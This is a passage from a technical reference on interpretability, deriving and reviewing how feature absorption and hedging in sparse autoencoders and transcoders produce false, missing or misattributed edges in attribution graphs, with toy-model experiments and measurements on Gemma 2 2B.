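$$\mathbb E[\mathbf x\mathbf x^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are how often each feature occurs, and the off-diagonal entry is how often the two occur together. The top eigenvalue is 0.430 and the average squared length of an input is 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.430 = 0.070.

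The result depends on squaring the error. If the loss were the length of the error vector, the clean latent would be best at these frequencies, because the increase and the reduction in error would both grow in proportion to $\theta$, and the increase would fall on inputs with $\mathbf f_1$ alone, which are three times as common. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total, so a small error on the 30% lowers the loss by reducing the larger error on the 10%.

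A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this. The latent is active on the same 40% of inputs whether or not it contains $\mathbf f_2$, so a penalty that counts active latents is the same in both cases. Chanin and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 and reported no change in the minimum. By the formulas above, the minimum moves toward more blending, but by less than a fifth of a degree. When they reversed the frequencies, so that $\mathbf f_1$ occurred alone on 10% of inputs and with $\mathbf f_2$ on 30%, the best latent was close to an even blend, at about 40 degrees.

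The simpler hedging formula given earlier, $\beta=P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid\text{not }f_1)$, predicts 0.25 units of $\mathbf f_2$ for each unit of $\mathbf f_1$. The ratio here is 0.30 because the formula assumes the encoder reads only $\mathbf f_1$, while this encoder also reads $\mathbf f_2$. This makes the activation larger on exactly the inputs where the extra $\mathbf f_2$ is useful.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) prove in *Sparse but Wrong* that the pull caused by too few latents also arises when $\mathbf f_2$ has its own latent but a limit on the number of active latents keeps that latent off.

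The argument carries over to transcoders most simply when the MLP copies both features at equal strength. The problem then differs from the SAE case only in the choice of directions, and the best latent is the same blend. Tang and colleagues' general theorems don't cover hedging, because their approximation of the loss uses only inputs with a single feature present, and hedging comes from inputs where two features are present.

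### Edges that leave a hedged latent

The edges calculated from here on are this reference's own derivations. Both papers on hedging studied SAEs and measured no edges.

Suppose the MLP copies both features from the signals of "def" and "return", as before. $T$ is again a later latent that reads only "in a function", and $U$ is one that reads only "in a return statement". The edges below count only this MLP's contribution.

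| Token | Target | Edge from $H$ | Edge from error node | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a function only | $T$ | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| In a function only | $U$ | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |
| In a return statement | $T$ | 1.19 | −0.19 | 1 |
| In a return statement | $U$ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

On an ordinary function token, $H$ has an activation of 0.957 and writes 0.290 of that along $\mathbf f_2$. This creates a false edge of 0.28 to $U$, which the error node cancels. On a return-statement token, the activation rises to 1.25, but the edge to $U$ is only 0.36 instead of 1, and the error node supplies the rest. That edge also has the wrong source, since a researcher would read it as the effect of being in a function.

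The false edge in the second row won't usually appear in a graph, because $U$ has a total input of 0 there and is off. The edge does appear if something else activates $U$. For example, if an attention head brings "in a return statement" from an earlier token with strength 1, the graph shows three edges into $U$: 1 from the true source, 0.28 from $H$ and −0.28 from the error node. The last two cancel in the total, but the influence score uses absolute values, so the true source gets only 64% of the influence on $U$, and $H$ and the error node get 18% each.

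Ablating $H$ would seem to confirm this false edge, even though the real MLP wrote no $\mathbf f_2$ on this token. The ablation would subtract what $H$ writes from the real MLP's output, including 0.28 along $\mathbf f_2$ that the MLP never added, and $U$'s input would fall from 1 to 0.72, as the graph predicts.

The error also recurs from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector doesn't depend on the input. Ignoring the frozen normalisation, the direct-path weight from $H$ to $U$ at one token is therefore 0.290 on every prompt, and only the activation of $H$ changes. Averaging graphs over many prompts wouldn't remove the edge.

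### Edges that enter a hedged latent

The encoder of $H$ contains the same mixture, so its input edges have corresponding errors. On a return-statement token, $H$ receives an edge of 0.957 from "def" and one of 0.290 from "return". The graph therefore attributes 23% of $H$'s input to "return", although "in a function" doesn't depend on that keyword in the real model. Under absorption, the edge from "return" to the latent labelled "in a function" had the opposite sign. It was −1, which switched the latent off.

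The consequences are worse for paths through $H$, because each path has an error at both ends. Of the 0.36 that $H$ sends to $U$, 0.28 traces back to "def" and 0.08 to "return", although "return" is the only cause in the real model. We can use the frozen graph to predict the inputs to $T$ and $U$ after removing either cause.

| Cause removed | $T$, real model | $T$, graph | $U$, real model | $U$, graph |
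|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "def" | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.72 |
| "return" | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.92 |

The graph is nearly right about the effect of "def" on $T$, but it has the causes of $U$ the wrong way round. Most of the true effect of "return" on $U$ runs through the error node, which keeps its value from the original run when we remove a cause. Re-running the replacement model gives the same predictions, as long as $H$ uses a plain ReLU, because $H$ stays active in every row.

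### When the MLP does more than copy

Assuming that the MLP copies both features at equal strength may make hedging look milder and tidier than it is in a transcoder. If the MLP instead writes $\mathbf f_2$ at twice the strength of $\mathbf f_1$, with the same frequencies, missing $\mathbf f_2$ adds four times as much squared error as before. If the encoder and decoder can differ, the best single latent in this case has the encoder $(0.71,\,1.41)$ and the decoder $(0.71,\,0.71)$, where each pair gives the amounts of $\mathbf f_1$ and $\mathbf f_2$.

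This latent writes the two features equally and reads the rarer one twice as strongly. On a token with $\mathbf f_1$ alone, its edges to $T$ and $U$ are both 0.5, when they should be 1 and 0. The rule that hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike therefore holds for SAEs, or for MLPs that scale the features equally. In a transcoder, a difference between the encoder and decoder vectors does not rule out hedging.

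CLTs can also hedge in another way, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for each later layer. With the encoder and all other latents fixed, the squared error at each layer determines the best decoder vector for that layer. A latent in layer 2 may then write into layer 10 a share of any feature that the layer-10 MLP tends to write on the same tokens, even if the model computes that feature from something the layer-2 latent never read. This can happen only to the extent that the layer-10 feature lacks a good latent of its own. As with absorption, the summed CLT edge would not show which part came from such a correlation.

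### One cause, many weak edges

A common feature without a latent may correlate with many features that do have latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this situation in a proof about the similarity of decoder vectors. Each latent has the decoder

$$\mathbf d_i=\sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\;\mathbf f_i+\gamma_i\,\mathbf g ,$$

where $\mathbf f_i$ is the latent's own feature, $\mathbf g$ is the shared feature without a latent, and $\gamma_i$ is the amount mixed in. They take the $\gamma_i$ as given and use them to show that mixing makes the decoders more alike. The same expression also gives the edges.

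Suppose a later latent $V$ reads only $\mathbf g$, and a token has $\mathbf g$ and ten other features present, all at strength 1. Each of those ten has a latent with $\gamma_i=0.05$ and an encoder equal to its decoder. The reference graph has one edge of weight 1 from $\mathbf g$ to $V$. The dictionary's graph has ten edges of about 0.05 each, plus an error edge of 0.48. On tokens with these ten features, the blend has a lower squared error than the clean dictionary if $\mathbf g$ is present on more than about a quarter of the tokens.

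By the earlier definitions, this edge is both duplicated and misattributed, because its weight is spread over several edges and each starts at a latent with the wrong label. The error node is the largest single source. If pruning removes the ten weak edges, the graph shows no interpretable source for $V$'s activation.

Tracing further back doesn't recover the cause of $\mathbf g$ either. That cause has an edge of only 0.05 into each of the ten latents, so its paths to $V$ have a combined strength of $10\times0.05^2=0.025$. About 95% of the latents' input to $V$ traces back to the causes of the ten other features.

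Supernodes are less useful here than for the three "Digital" latents, whose labels made it obvious that they belonged together. The ten hedged latents could have unrelated labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group latents by their incoming and outgoing edges rather than by label, which might put the ten in one supernode. But that supernode would also contain the ten features the latents were labelled for, with all their causes and effects.

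### False inhibition

If two features tend to exclude each other, the blend can contain a negative amount of the missing one, but only with a decoder bias. The eigenvector calculation can't produce a negative amount because the entries of its matrix are frequencies, which are never negative.

Chanin and colleagues give an example in which $\mathbf f_2$ occurs on 10% of inputs that contain $\mathbf f_1$ and on 20% of those that don't. Suppose the latent has activation 1 exactly when $\mathbf f_1$ is present. When the latent is off, the best constant guess for the amount of $\mathbf f_2$ is 0.2, which the bias supplies. When the latent is on, the best guess is 0.1, so it has to write −0.1 along $\mathbf f_2$ to correct the bias.

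On a token where both features are present, a target that reads $\mathbf f_2$ then receives 0.2 from the bias, −0.1 from the latent and 0.9 from the error node. The graph shows $\mathbf f_1$ inhibiting the target, but in the model $\mathbf f_1$ has no effect on it. The negative edge only reflects how rarely the two features occur together in the training data. Absorption, by contrast, could hide a real inhibitory edge.

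Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider negative mixtures especially harmful because many features in language exclude each other. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The resulting false inhibitory edges could be numerous, but the formula for $\beta$ implies that most would be weak. $\beta$ can't be lower than $-P(f_2\mid\text{not }f_1)$, so if "Harry Potter" occurs on one token in 10,000, the false inhibition is at most about 0.0001 at unit strength. A strong false inhibitory edge requires a common feature without a latent, and common features are the ones a dictionary is most likely to represent.

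This limit applies to dictionaries with too few latents. A low cap on active latents also produced negative mixtures in trained SAEs, but the theory is less clear in that case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the negative sign to their proof, which assumes no bias. But the pull in that proof comes from inputs where both features have positive strength, so it is always toward a positive mixture.

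The type of transcoder may also affect whether false inhibition occurs. The per-layer transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have a decoder bias, but the equations Ameisen and colleagues give for their CLT don't include one. A latent that is active on every token could serve as the bias, because a bias behaves like a feature that is always on, as Chanin and colleagues note.

### What error nodes can reveal

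Unlike absorption, hedging usually can't leave the error nodes empty, because one latent can write along only one direction, while $\mathbf f_1$ and $\mathbf f_1+\mathbf f_2$ point in two different directions. Each false or weakened edge in the first table comes with an error edge that makes up the difference. This helps anyone checking a graph, but error edges aren't proof of hedging, for several reasons.

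Hedging reduces reconstruction error. In the main example, a clean one-latent dictionary would leave 20% of the average squared output unexplained, while the hedged one leaves 14%. Someone comparing the two by reconstruction error would therefore choose the hedged dictionary, despite its false edges. On a return-statement token, the clean dictionary's error node would supply all of $U$'s input from this MLP, which correctly shows that the dictionary has no latent for the cause. Hedging reduces that share to 64% and assigns the rest to $H$.

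The sign is also weakest where the features are most strongly correlated. With the reversed frequencies, where $\mathbf f_2$ accompanies $\mathbf f_1$ three times out of four, $H$ sends 0.91 to $U$ on a return-statement token and the error node sends only 0.09, so the graph looks almost complete. The mistake is obvious only on the less common tokens with $\mathbf f_1$ alone, where $H$ sends 0.49 to $U$ and the error node cancels it. If the two features always occurred together in the training data, the error would vanish on all such data, and only an unusual prompt or an intervention could reveal the blend.

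Hedging is only one of many causes of error edges. Ameisen and colleagues attribute them partly to concepts for which the dictionary has no latent, which can happen without hedging. They also found that unusual prompts produce them. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. An L1 penalty also adds errors by making latents activate too weakly, so the error node supplies the missing part of edges that are otherwise correct.

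Error nodes are common even on ordinary prompts. For the phrase "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small research model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give the CLT graph a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes instead of at the prompt's tokens. The score was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. We should therefore expect an error edge into a given target whether or not any latent is hedged.

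A change of sign would be more informative. In the main example, the error node's edge to $U$ is −0.28 on tokens with $\mathbf f_1$ alone and +0.64 on tokens with both features. If $\mathbf f_2$ lacked a latent but $H$ were free of hedging, the two values would be 0 and +1. A researcher could collect tokens where $H$ is active and check whether the edges from $H$ and the error node have opposite signs on the tokens without $\mathbf f_2$. This requires knowing which tokens contain $\mathbf f_2$, the feature that the dictionary failed to identify. It also requires many tokens, because an error node combines all the transcoder's errors at that layer and token, and on any single prompt the other errors could be larger than the one caused by hedging.

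## Experiments with known features and circuits

The calculations so far assumed what a trained dictionary looks like. Researchers use toy models to test whether training produces such dictionaries. These are small datasets or networks whose features or computations the researchers choose, so they can compare what a dictionary learned with the right answer. The toy models of absorption and hedging all use SAEs, and researchers haven't measured edges in any of them. But the reported activations and vectors often imply what the edges would have been. Researchers have also built toy models with transcoders, but to study other errors.

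### Absorption with four known features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on inputs built from four features. The features were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and each was either absent or present with strength 1. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. Each input was the sum of the features present. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and a small L1 penalty.

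When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, and each latent read and wrote a single feature. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, with its overall frequency still at 5%, the latent for feature 0 still wrote the right direction but stayed off whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 wrote both features. Features 2 and 3 were still independent, and their latents each continued to read and write a single feature.

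This is full absorption, as the theory predicted. Only the firing pattern changed between the two runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption, not the width of the SAE or an overlap between directions. The two clean latents also suggest that the damage to a graph would be local, and that edges between features outside any hierarchy would still be right.

Features in a language model probably vary in strength, and a latent that writes two features in a fixed ratio can't represent a change in only one of them. Chanin and colleagues tested this by letting the parent's strength vary around 1. The parent's latent then stayed weakly active on most inputs that contained the child, to correct for this variation. The table gives the activations from their experiment and the implied edges to a later target $T$ that reads only the parent's direction.

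| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Edge to $T$ from parent's latent | Edge to $T$ from child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 | 0.78 |

The implied edges depend on the assumption that the SAE reconstructs the second input exactly, so that the child's latent supplies whatever the parent's latent doesn't. The reported activation of 1.27 supports this, because a latent with a decoder of length one needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+0.78^2}\approx1.27$ to write 1 unit of the child and 0.78 units of the parent.

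Training therefore produced the partial absorption described earlier, with $\delta$ at about 0.78. The edge from the child's latent is too large, and it is also constant. As the parent's strength falls from 1.00 to 0.90, $T$'s input falls by 0.10, entirely through the weaker edge. If pruning removed that edge, $T$ would appear not to depend on the parent's strength when graphs from different prompts were compared.

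Absorption doesn't need a perfect hierarchy either. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. With both present, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 and the child's had 1.05, which implies edges to $T$ of 0.67 and 0.33. This absorption is milder, but it adds an error when the child occurs alone. The child's latent then had an activation of 0.95 and would have had an edge of about 0.30 to $T$, although the parent was absent. An error node would have to cancel this edge. Absorption in a loose hierarchy can thus produce the kind of error-node contribution that the theory associated with hedging.

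The researchers also found absorption without an L1 penalty, in a toy model with 12 features. They used a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the highest activations in each batch so that an average of $k$ latents are active per input. They set $k$ to 2. By the stated frequencies, a clean dictionary would need 2.14 active latents on average, which is over this limit, while an absorbing one would need only 1.90. With a limit above 2.14, both dictionaries could reconstruct every input, and nothing in the loss would favour absorption. We can't tell from the experiment which of the two training would then find.

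### Hedging with a single latent

Chanin and colleagues studied hedging in a simple case with two perpendicular features and an SAE with one latent. Feature $f_1$ occurred in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often $f_2$ occurred with and without $f_1$.

| Relation | $P(f_2\mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2\mid\text{not }f_1)$ | What the latent learned | Effect of a larger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | $f_1$ only | No hedging to remove |
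| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | None |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | Removes the $f_2$ |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | None |

In the hierarchical case, the trained SAE's encoder and decoder each contained about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$. This closely matches the ratio of 0.24 that the eigenvector calculation in the previous section gives for these frequencies, which supports the edges derived from that calculation.

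The L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated, because only then did blending make the latent fire more often. A latent that reads some $f_2$ also activates when $f_2$ occurs alone, which happened in 7.5% of inputs, so it would be active on 32.5% of inputs instead of 25%. An L1 coefficient of 0.001 was too small to prevent this blending, but 0.1 was enough. With negative correlation, the latent reads a negative amount of $f_2$, which can't activate it, so the penalty has no more effect than it does in a hierarchy. Even with positive correlation, Chanin and colleagues expect the penalty to work only if the correlation is weak enough.

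It's unclear whether this remedy would work for the transcoders used in attribution graphs. Many of them use JumpReLU, whose threshold could keep a blended latent off when $f_2$ occurs alone. Blending would then add no active latents, so the penalty would not remove it. Where the penalty works, the edge from the latent becomes correct, but $f_2$ still has no latent, so its effects would move to the error node or the bias.

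A feature without a latent can distort a graph even if it is uncorrelated with the other features. In the independent case, the latent was clean, but the SAE's decoder bias contained $f_2$ with a strength of 0.2, equal to the feature's frequency. A target that reads $f_2$ would receive 0.2 from the bias on every token, and the error node would contribute −0.2 on tokens without $f_2$ and 0.8 on tokens with it.

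With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features without hedging in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even at the low penalty. This is expected if hedging is caused by having too few latents. In a strict hierarchy, however, a second latent leads to absorption, so adding it would reverse the sign of the edge from the child's evidence to the parent's latent.

### Too few active latents

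Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs to show the blending that their proof predicts when too few latents may be active at once. Their first toy model had five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were otherwise independent. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with five latents, one for each feature.

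With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all the features. Another SAE, initialized at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it, so the error did not come from failing to find that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each mixed in some of feature 0, but none of each other. With a correlation of −0.4, they mixed in a negative amount of feature 0, and with no correlation, they did not mix in feature 0. Lowering L0 further increased the mixing, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features.

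The effect on edges resembles the earlier example of one cause with many weak edges, except that the common feature now has its own latent. A target that reads feature 0 would receive an edge from the latent for feature 0 and extra edges from the latents for any other active features. When feature 0 was absent, those extra edges would be false, and the error node would have to cancel them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents blended features, but many stayed correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and those for common features were the most distorted.

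At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore mean choosing the blended one, as with hedging caused by too little width. Both dictionaries had 50 latents, so their widths wouldn't have revealed the blending either.

The results also depended on how L0 changed during training. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features. One whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many blended features, at least over 5,000 further training steps. This favours Anthropic's gradually rising sparsity penalty, provided L0 never falls too low. Encouragingly, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients without being set directly.

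A correct L0 can't make up for too little width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the cleanest SAEs had an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at a time, but their latents still contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. A good L0 could therefore reduce blending in a narrow transcoder but not eliminate it. In a language model the right L0 is unknown, and these experiments give no reason to think one value suits every layer.

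### A language model whose neurons are known

Perpendicular features that a researcher switches on at random are much simpler than those of a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) aims for a more realistic test by using a small language model whose own neurons can serve as the ground truth. The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute at any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors.

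Each neuron has a key vector, which it reads, and a value vector, which it writes. These correspond to a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The neurons are also easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. Given only a description of a neuron's top examples, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron was active on new text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's neurons.

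Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer's MLP and a transcoder on its input and output. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active per token, to match the MLP. For each neuron, the researchers found the decoder vector closest to its value vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder also had roughly a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. It still outperformed the SAE when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the method of enforcing sparsity.

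According to the researchers, this is because a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does to its inputs, while an SAE can use any convenient set of directions that rebuilds the output. This suggests that errors measured on SAEs may overstate those of transcoders. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 is still far from a match. If every decoder vector had this similarity, about half of each vector's squared length would lie outside the true direction, and that part could add false effects on later latents. The average could also come from a mixture of good matches and complete misses.

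The experiment doesn't test absorption or hedging directly. Korznikov and colleagues didn't vary the hierarchy or correlation among the neurons, and the stories determined how often the neurons fired together. They also matched the width and L0 to the correct values, an advantage that practical transcoders lack and that should make hedging as mild as possible.

The experiment also does not test edges, because its comparison covers a single layer and there are no edges between the latents of different transcoders. The paper does trace circuits, including one with 11 neurons that predicts "eat" after a sentence about a hungry character, but it finds them by ablating the model's neurons rather than by building transcoder graphs.

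The neurons may also be an imperfect standard for absorption. The model trained under a limit of eight active neurons, so its training, like a dictionary's, favored having one specific neuron perform a general neuron's function. A latent that copied such a neuron would be correct, like the word-by-word lookups in the theory section, and such latents could be identified here from the neurons' weights.

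The paper uses "absorbed" for an effect other than feature absorption. When the researchers compressed the 8,192 neurons into an MLP with 1,024 ordinary neurons, original neurons that had often fired together came to share the same smaller set of neurons. This is closer to hedging, because it results from too little width and no general unit stops firing.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

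Transcoders can also give a wrong account of a computation for reasons other than absorption or hedging. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small network that computes "$a$ differs from $b$, and $c$ differs from $d$". Each input is 1 or −1, and the researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

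Each neuron detects one way in which a pair can differ. The second layer has one neuron, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. A correct graph must therefore have two steps, first from the inputs to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and then from those neurons to $i$.

A CLT with 32 latents per layer was trained on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the values for both layers. The other four detected inputs for which one of the pairs didn't differ. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the two steps, with latents in the second layer that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

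The CLT's graph therefore has no edge from the first-layer results to $i$, and an intervention would show that this is a mistake. Suppose $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, so $e$ and $g$ are both 1. If we remove $e$ before the second layer, $i$ falls from 1 to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1)=0$. The CLT's graph implies that $i$ stays at 1, because a first-layer latent has already written it.

This shortcut resembles absorption. In both, a specific latent supplies the output of a more general one, the general one is inactive, and the error nodes are empty. Sparsity is part of the cause in both cases, since one active latent replaces several. But absorption can happen within a single layer, while the shortcut requires latents that write to later layers, so switching to per-layer transcoders would prevent the shortcut but not absorption. In the graph, absorption moves an edge to a source with the wrong label, often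 at the same layer, whereas the shortcut removes a step and moves the source to an earlier layer.

The shortcut is unusually easy in the toy model because the CLT has 32 latents per layer and only 16 possible input combinations to memorise. A function of 20 binary inputs would have more than a million combinations, and a CLT might then have to represent the intermediate results. The experiment shows that a CLT can reconstruct a network perfectly and still have the wrong circuit, but not how often this happens in a language model.

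### A latent for one repeated input

Olah's toy model, mentioned in the theory section, produces missing edges in a single-layer transcoder without a hierarchy. The network computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, $y_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$. The natural dictionary has one latent for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side. When every input was random, a transcoder with a tanh penalty learned almost exactly this dictionary.

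An L1 penalty gave a messier result, because the transcoder learned duplicate latents with its spare capacity. Duplicates that were active together would split one true edge into several. This is a rare case where the true edge behind the duplicates is known, but Olah mentions it only in passing and didn't measure how much each duplicate contributed.

Olah then mixed in many copies of one input, $\mathbf{p}=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. When $\mathbf{p}$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that recognised this input and wrote the whole answer:

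$$\mathbf{p}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}-b).$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the latent reads its input, not the sparsity coefficient. The ordinary latents for the first three coordinates rotated so that they stayed inactive on $\mathbf{p}$, leaving one active latent in place of three. This kind of single latent appeared only with both repetition and sparsity pressure, and its strength depended on the product of the two.

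Suppose a later latent in a graph for $\mathbf{p}$ reads only $y_1$. In the real network, $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. In the transcoder's graph, the path runs through the special latent, which reads $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ equally, so each gets a third of the attribution. The latent writes the correct output only if $3\lambda-b=1$, and since $b$ is positive, $\lambda$ must be more than a third. The frozen graph therefore predicts that removing $x_2$ would lower $y_1$ by more than a third, when in fact it would have no effect.

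As in absorption, general latents stop firing and a specific one takes over their outgoing edges. In absorption, however, the specific latent represents a real feature of the model, such as "short", and is active wherever that feature occurs. The latent for $\mathbf{p}$ exists only because that one input was common in the transcoder's training data. The three coordinates of $\mathbf{p}$ are otherwise independent, so no feature implies another. Varying the context could distinguish the two cases. An absorbing latent should stay active on new examples of the child feature, while a latent for a repeated input should switch off once the input no longer closely resembles the original.

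When Olah added a penalty for differences between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's, the special latent disappeared, but the ordinary latents remained slightly rotated.

### Edges that no toy model has measured

No published toy model appears to measure transcoder edges under absorption or hedging. The existing toy models with hierarchies and controlled correlations use SAEs, which describe one set of activations and have no later layer for edges to connect to. The toy models with transcoders have known computations, but their experiments don't vary hierarchy or correlation to measure the effect on edges.

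Larger synthetic benchmarks don't measure effects on edges either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) combines hierarchy, correlation and superposition in one artificial dataset. With stronger correlations, SAEs explained more of the variance but their latents detected the true features slightly less well, as hedging would predict. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 features and two scores. One compares decoder vectors with the true directions, and the other compares when latents and features are active. A child latent whose decoder includes the parent's direction should lower the first score, and a parent latent that fails to activate should lower the second, but neither score measures how much a later latent's input would change.

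*GraphGhost* (2025) uses transcoders to trace circuits in a five-layer transformer trained on artificial 10-node graphs, in which the start and end points are three steps apart. The correct path through each graph is known, but it doesn't reveal which features the transformer uses to find it, so there are no known true values to compare the circuit's edges with.

Researchers could probably test these distortions directly by setting the weights of a two-layer network by hand, as in the Boolean example, and feeding it features with a known hierarchy. They could then train transcoders of several widths and compare every edge with the network's own weights. For features that vary in strength, the absorption experiments suggest that most of the parent's edge would move to the child's latent and the rest would stay. The sparse language model could support a more realistic test because its key and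 value vectors are known at every layer.

Such a test could also settle some questions that the theory leaves open. One is whether a tanh penalty has little effect on a dictionary that starts with clean latents. Researchers could check this by starting at the correct solution, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did for L0. Another is whether CLTs absorb more than per-layer transcoders because their extra decoders add so little to the penalty. A third is how absorption and hedging affect edges that pass through attention heads from one token to another. Many edges in a real attribution graph do this, but all the toy models of absorption and hedging treat each input separately.

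## Measurements on dictionaries trained on language models

Toy models show that training can produce absorption and hedging, but they don't show how often this happens in dictionaries trained on real language models, where nobody chose the features. To measure absorption in these dictionaries, researchers need at least one property whose correct value they know for every token. Most studies use the first letter of a word, because nobody has to label it by hand and the model must represent the letter somewhere to name it. Almost all the dictionaries in these studies are SAEs, and none of the studies measured how absorption or hedging changes the edges of an attribution graph.

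### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using the Gemma Scope SAEs for its residual stream. Their prompts list a few words, each followed by its first letter, and end with a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the new word's token. A linear probe is a classifier that finds the direction that best separates two groups, such as words that start with S and words that don't. The probe gives an estimate of the parent's direction that doesn't depend on the SAE.

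One of the SAEs, for layer 3, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". The latent's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are on S-words) and recall (the share of S-words it fires on), is 0.81 out of 1. But latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

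The decoder of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. An edge's weight is the product of the same two quantities. A later latent that reads the probe's direction would therefore receive about as much from latent 1085 on the word "short" as from latent 6510 on an ordinary S-word.

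In the earlier two-feature example, the absorbing latent wrote parent and child equally, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent. The real latent is much harder to recognise because its similarity is only 0.12. The S direction therefore makes up about 1.4% of the decoder's squared length, and a researcher inspecting the decoder could easily dismiss that component as noise.

To find out whether the model uses this small component, Chanin and colleagues zeroed each active latent in turn and kept the SAE's error term, so that nothing else changed. They scored the model's answer by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.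 So the model's answer depended on the S component and not on whatever else the latent encodes about "short".

This is strong evidence that an SAE attributes the effect of a general feature to a specific latent in a real model. Although the experiment measured the effect on the final answer, not on a later latent, a graph built from this SAE could not show an edge from latent 6510 on this word, because that latent is inactive.

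### Counting absorbed tokens

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric, the absorption rate, with the following steps for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the single best one and add another for as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
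2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are off.
3. On those tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each active latent, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

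The absorption rate is then

$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

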